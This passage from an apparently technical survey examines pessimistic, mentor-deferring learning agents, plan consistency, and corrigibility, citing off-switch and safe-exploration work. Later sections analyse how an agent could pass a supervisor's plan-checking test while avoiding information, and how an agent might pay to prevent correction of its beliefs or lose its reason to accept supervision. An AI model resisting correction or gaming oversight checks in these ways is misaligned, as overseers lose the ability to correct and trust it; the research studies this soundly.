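The same thing happens in Yanç's example if the agent can bet on whichever state the signal indicates. Following the signal wins 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1 with probability 0.2, so the expected payoff is 0.6 in either state, twice the sure 0.3. But after either signal, an agent using the inherited set values the bet at only 0.26 and takes the sure amount. A learner that refits its set to within 0.1 of its estimate values the bet at 0.40 and happens to keep to the plan.

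Yanç separates the two problems by making each belief set rectangular, so that following the signal is worth only 0.26 from the start. A rectangular set is consistent with its own updates, but a set refitted later may still conflict with them. Yanç proves that a fixed original model, its rectangular version and the refitted sets lead to the same choices in every decision problem only if neither kind of conflict occurs.

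### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Some agents that reselect their belief set can also hand control to a supervisor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that starts with prior probabilities for a countable list of world-models, one of which must be true. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of all the models by Bayes' rule.
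2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models.
4. It either takes that policy's next action or lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose instead.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its current beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero.

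The agent's set of models at one step is generally not the Bayesian update of its previous set. Suppose β = 0.9 and models A, B and C have probabilities 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. The agent plans with A and B alone. It then observes an event to which C assigned probability 1 and A and B each assigned 1/2. The probabilities become 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, and C enters the set. If the agent's plan is disastrous under C, the agent abandons the plan, although updating A and B alone would have given it no reason to. The agent could have foreseen this, but it is naive in the sense used for the urn, because it evaluates each policy as if it would follow that policy forever. This is an inference from the definitions, since Cohen and Hutter don't discuss dynamic consistency.

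They prove three main results:

- With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring tends to zero.
- For any event in a suitable complexity class, a β close enough to 1 makes it as likely as one wishes that the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Either the mentor causes it or it doesn't happen.

The third result holds even if no one describes the event. For every such event, the list includes a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed until then. If β is high enough, the twin is always in the set, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

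The threshold β may have to be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and its twin has a prior of 0.00001, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that starting with a long period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model.

### Whether deferring limits the harm of a changed plan

The guarantee about unprecedented events holds at every step, even if the agent changes its plan, because the pessimistic twin stays in the belief set as other models enter and leave. Deferring to the mentor matters only when every action looks worthless.

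The mentor gives no such protection against a costly but familiar change of plan. An agent that has already paid a dealer's fee to swap tickets does nothing unprecedented by paying it again. The rule for deferring to the mentor compares the agent's present worst case with what the mentor might earn from then on, and does not take the abandoned plan into account. These are inferences from the rule, which Cohen and Hutter designed for a different purpose.

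Cohen and Hutter's performance result doesn't limit the losses from early changes of plan either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that such guarantees judge the agent from the position its past errors have left it in. An agent that has entered "Hell" counts as successful because no policy could do better from there, so the measure leaves out the losses from early changes of plan. These losses should become rarer, since Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the set eventually agree with the truth about the policy the agent is following. Reselecting the set then makes little difference to those predictions.

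### Later agents that fall back on a safe policy

Plaut and colleagues propose an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path, so regret includes the full loss from a fatal first move. Both the regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps T. The agent must be able to judge how similar two situations are and apply what it learned in one to the other. If situations vary in n dimensions, the bound on regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 before constants, so the guarantee is weak until T is very large.

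*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the reselected set with a single Bayesian mixture of all the models. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it expects that trying anything new would risk a large loss for little gain. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and for longer periods at random times. The agent's regret relative to its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any small ε, whereas the 2020 result gives no rate. The paper also gives a tighter safety bound, under which the agent does not trigger any sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

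The agent's own planner has one prior and uses Bayes' rule, so new evidence can't make it reverse a plan in the way that reselecting a belief set can. However, the planner ignores the chance that a mentor will interrupt, and interruptions become rare very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the published schedule implies that mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

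*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) limits changes of plan more directly. Before taking an action from its learned policy, the agent adds up the costs so far, the cost of the action, and a pessimistic estimate of what a known safe policy would cost from then on. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, the agent follows the safe policy instead. With high probability, this keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode. Because the total includes costs already incurred, changing plans does not reset the budget.

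### What a supervisor could check

The results of these works suggest how a supervisor might compare an agent's plans with its later choices, though none of the works proposes doing so. The supervisor would ask the agent to state in advance what it will do after each possible observation, then record what it does. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 possible histories, so the supervisor would have to focus on those where a change of plan would matter most.

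An agent that departs from its stated plan has not necessarily lied. It may have refitted its belief set, updated prior by prior when the plan relied on a hedge, or made an observation that nobody had listed. An agent with poor judgement can also pass the test. A sophisticated agent can pay to avoid information and still pass, because it states only plans that it expects to follow. A resolute agent passes even if its original beliefs fit the world badly.

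The supervisor would learn more if the agent also had to record its belief set. The supervisor could then shift the old set by the evidence and compare it with the new one to see whether the agent has refitted. In the example, the supervisor would expect 0.63 to 0.90 and find 0.70 to 0.90. By Yanç's bound, the resulting loss is at most 0.27 for a single choice. The supervisor can repeat this for any fully specified problem, but the hardness result rules out a quick general method of certifying the agent against every reward in a family.

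### Whether an agent that keeps its plans is harder to correct

Research on correcting agents has mostly been about whether an agent would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth 1 on average if the person knows the true value and allows only the good action. A robot that is certain the action is worth 2 gains nothing by waiting. If the person chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth only 1.6 to that robot.

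*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves the general result that deferring to a fallible person is never optimal for a robot that is certain about what the person wants. This suggests that a learner that keeps shrinking its belief set about people's wishes may eventually lose its reason to accept supervision.

None of these sources covers whether holding to a first plan makes an agent harder to correct. That probably depends on whether the plan provided for the correction. If an agent planned to stop when told to, keeping to the plan makes it easier to control. It will stop if it is resolute or uses the infra-Bayesian update, which counts the off-branch value. If it updates prior by prior, it may prefer to carry on once it hears the instruction, just as the agent in the urn example prefers red once it hears "not yellow".

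If the supervisors discover a mistake that the plan did not allow for, such as an urn with 20 red balls instead of 30, they need to replace the agent's belief set. An agent that judges everything by its first set will see the replacement as a loss. In Yanç's example, an agent that still uses the inherited set after the signal would pay up to 0.04 to prevent the refit. A learner that refits routinely has no such reason to protect its old set, but it might also drop a commitment to obey.

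A designer could separate obedience from planning. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of distinct utilities and proves that these are enough for it to accept correction in a one-step version of the off-switch game, then extends the approach to several steps. The agent in the one-step game has no earlier plan, so that result leaves open how an agent with a plan would respond to a correction the plan did not account for.
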